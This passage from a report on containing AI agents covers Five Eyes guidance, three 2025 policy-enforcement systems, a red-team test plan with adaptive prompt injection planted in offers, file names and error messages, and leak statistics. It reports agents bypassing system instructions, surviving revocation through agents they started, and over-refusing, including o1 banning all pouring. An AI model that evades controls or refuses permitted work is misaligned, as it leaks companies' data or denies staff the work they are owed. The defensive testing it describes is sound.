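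The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current security tests only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after minor changes in wording. They conclude that these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until the methods improve, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Emails to suppliers call for caution because they can't be reversed.

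But much of the work that people want to delegate involves sensitive data. In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) suggested that agents could help government by, for example, gathering data for compliance reviews and collating information so that staff can approve applications. Both tasks would usually involve personal or commercial details. A ban could also push staff to use their own agents, which many have already tried to build. The Five Eyes guidance itself recommends human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, so it evidently allows for some agents doing more than trivial work.

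The advice is sensible for a company that can't enforce limits or test them, but a company that can do both would do better to decide item by item. The agent needs the contract, and the supplier already has a copy, so the main danger is that the contract reaches someone else. A short list of allowed recipients reduces that danger. The agent doesn't need the memo, so the memo should stay out.

### Turning written rules into checks

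Someone has to translate a rule such as "the agent may send data only to permitted recipients" into something a computer can enforce. Researchers have tried writing the rules by hand, extracting them from policy documents, and having a second model apply the policy.

#### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has three main parts. The trigger is an event, such as a bank transfer the agent is about to make. The check is a condition, such as the recipient not being a verified family member. The enforcement is the software's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a set action, or make the model reconsider. For the renewal, the trigger would be an outgoing email, the check would be whether the address is outside the company, and the enforcement would be to ask the officer.

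With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by a coding agent. It also stopped every hazardous task that a simulated household robot had been completing, while the robot's success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took about three milliseconds. But AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers, so a company using it has to anticipate each danger. Progent instead blocks any call that no rule allows.

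The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, which caught 87.3% of the risky code. For the robot, they report a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, so most of what the rules stopped was hazardous, but they missed more than a quarter of the hazards. The paper also gives 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, which doesn't fit the 71.0% recall, so the robot figures should be read with some caution.

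#### ShieldAgent

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from the policy documents themselves:

1. A model extracts each policy, with its definitions, its scope and a reference to the original text.
2. It turns the policy into logical rules made of statements that are either true or false, such as "the user has given consent".
3. It splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. Experts may then correct the result.
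4. The software groups the rules by action, so that deleting data and buying a product call up different rules.
5. When the agent is about to act, a guard agent works out which statements are true and checks the relevant rules.

Each rule has a weight, because some extracted rules are wrong and some matter less than others. The guard calculates how well the situation fits the weighted rules with the action (*P*₁) and without it (*P*₀), and permits the action if *P*₁ − *P*₀ ≥ *ε*, a threshold the company chooses. Weights reduce false alarms, but they let several minor rules outweigh an important one. A rule such as "never send the memo to a supplier" should be a fixed block instead.

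On recorded runs by web agents, the guard identified 90.1% of the broken rules and raised false alarms in 4.8% of cases. It did less well when giving feedback to a live agent. Its feedback raised the share of completed tasks that complied with policy from 22.8–67.9%, depending on the website, to 50.7–80.5%. That is a large improvement, but between a fifth and a half of the completed tasks still broke a rule.

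#### Policy-as-Prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes software that turns design documents into instructions for a separate model, which judges an agent's inputs and outputs. To write the instructions, one model finds the rules in the documents and sorts them into permitted and forbidden inputs and outputs, and another checks its work. The software then adds examples, and security engineers review the instructions before anyone uses them.

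Extraction was the weak point. The best model found 53.3% of the rules that engineers had identified for a human resources application, and 19.4% for a security application. Once the instructions were ready, GPT-4o classified 68% to 73% of test cases correctly. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence, with people reviewing the doubtful cases. It would be a poor defence for the memo on its own, since GPT-4o misclassified more than a quarter of the test cases.

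All three systems date from 2025, and newer models would probably extract rules better. The tests also measure different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank the systems.

#### What gets lost in translation

Words such as "sensitive", "necessary" and "appropriate" let a person use judgement, but software needs a fact it can observe. A model that has to decide what such a word covers may make the rule too narrow or too broad. In AgentSpec's tests, o1 protected the system files named in its examples but missed similar ones. Told not to pour liquids in ways that led to unsafe results, it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

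Similarly, "don't reveal our prices to suppliers" could become a block on one file, limits.docx, which would miss the copy in the contract folder. Or it could become a block on every number, which would stop the officer from asking about the supplier's own prices. The owner can guard against both mistakes by writing two examples beside each rule, one the software must block and one it must allow. The administrator then runs both examples whenever the rule changes.

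Purpose is harder to translate into file permissions, which don't record why the officer may read the memo. Requests that depend on purpose should go to the document's owner as exceptions.

#### Why an instruction is only a request

The quickest way to translate a policy is to paste it into the agent's standing instructions. This can help, as it did in the simulated offices, but compliance still depends on the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. To test whether a rule against sending certain emails is backed by a control, a company can check whether a prohibited email would still go out if the model didn't follow the rule.

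A second model that judges the agent's output is a stronger control than an instruction, because the agent can't overrule it. But the second model can also be wrong, so the evidence column should list its error rate.

### A test plan

The owner and the administrator can run five tests in a copy of the working environment. They need invented documents and a company-owned outside mailbox that stands in for the supplier's.

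1. **Ordinary tasks with planted secrets.** Put a false maximum price in a copy of the memo, using an unusual figure such as 48,317. Ask for the renewal in the ways staff would, including "be thorough" and "check everything we have". Search every email, web request and saved memory for the figure, and have someone read a sample for paraphrases. Record whether the agent finished the work as well, because an agent that refuses everything will never leak.
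2. **Hostile content that adapts.** Give a skilled tester two days and a full description of the defences. The tester writes instructions into the offer, the price page, a file name and an error message, and revises them after each failure. Record every attempt, since one success in five tries is much worse than one in 500.
3. **Forbidden flows without the model.** Send tool calls straight to the program that runs them, as if an attacker controlled the model completely. Try to open the memo, email the contract to a stranger, add a hidden recipient, put the false price in a web address, and send an email nobody has approved. Every call should fail.
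4. **A revocation drill.** Halfway through a task, ask the administrator to cut off the agent, and time how long it takes until the last successful read. Then look for anything that survived, such as a refresh token, a queued email, a scheduled run or a second agent that the first one started.
5. **Reconstruction from the log.** Give one task number to someone who didn't watch the task. They have an hour to establish what the agent read, what reached the model, what left, who approved it and which source influenced it. Compare their answers with a separate recording of the run.

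IMDA similarly recommends testing the whole workflow, repeating the tests with small variations, and using a realistic environment in which an untested agent can't affect the real world.

The third test is the easiest to run and the most informative about the controls. A good model might never try to open the memo, so the system could pass the first two tests even if the administrator had forgotten to restrict the folder. The third test would expose that mistake immediately because it doesn't involve the model.

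### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agent completes 100 renewals with planted secrets and leaks nothing. If the true leak rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

The company can therefore rule out leak rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but a 3% rate would still mean about 30 leaks in 1,000 similar tasks. After *n* runs without a leak, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

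| Result | Highest leak rate still plausible | Leaks to expect in 1,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 runs | 13.9% | 139 |
| 0 in 100 runs | 3.0% | 30 |
| 1 in 100 runs | 4.7% | 47 |
| 0 in 300 runs | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0 in 3,000 runs | 0.1% | 1 |

An agent that leaks in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a leak. Small tests also can't reliably show improvement, because a drop from five leaks in 100 runs to two could easily be luck.

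The runs may not be independent either. If the tester writes ten versions of the task and runs each ten times, a version that leaks once may leak nearly every time. In the extreme case, the 100 runs amount to only ten observations, and the highest plausible leak rate is 26%. Writing more versions is usually better than repeating the same ones. The search can also miss leaks. If it finds only 80% of them, a clean result from 100 independent runs allows a true rate of up to 3.7%.

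Whether 3% is acceptable depends on what a leak would cost. If leaking the memo would cost the company $50,000, a 3% risk means an expected loss of $1,500 per task, far more than the agent saves by doing an hour's work. If leaking the contract would cost $500, the expected loss is $15. A hundred clean runs could therefore justify letting the agent read the contract but not the memo.

These calculations apply only to tasks like the ones tested. They don't cover the second test, because an attacker looks for an input that works instead of picking one at random. They don't suit the third test either, because a fixed rule should block the same call every time. If even one such call gets through, the control has failed. The tester should try new kinds of call instead of repeating the same ones.

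### Signs that the policy has failed

A policy can pass its tests in March and no longer describe how people work in June. The owner and the administrator should look for these signs:

- **Unregistered agents.** The sign-in system or the network shows agents that nobody has listed, or a listed agent's owner has left the company.
- **Standing exceptions.** An exception meant for one message is still open a month later, or the same team keeps asking for the same one. The rule may be too strict for the work, in which case the owner should rewrite it.
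- **Approvals within seconds.** An email of 300 words takes about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so an officer who approves it in nine seconds hasn't read it all.
- **No refusals.** LatticeFlow AI, a vendor that lists controls for agents, treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. It can also mean that the drafts are good, so the company should occasionally plant a bad one, having told staff that it does this.
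- **No blocked calls.** A log without a single blocked call in months may mean that the agents behave well or that someone has switched off the checks. The third test can settle which.
- **A return to pasting.** Staff copy documents into personal accounts because the approved agent refuses too much.

Some changes call for a new test straight away:

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A tool, connector, permission or label | Forbidden flows |
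| The model or its standing instructions | Planted secrets and hostile content |
| The sign-in system, or the way agents start other agents | Revocation drill |
| The logging software or retention periods | Reconstruction from the log |
| An actual leak or a near miss | All five |

The company won't hear about every change, since vendors often alter connectors without notice. The administrator can automate the forbidden-flow test to run every night, because it doesn't need a model or a person. The other four tests take people's time, so twice a year is a reasonable minimum for an agent that can both read confidential files and write to outsiders.
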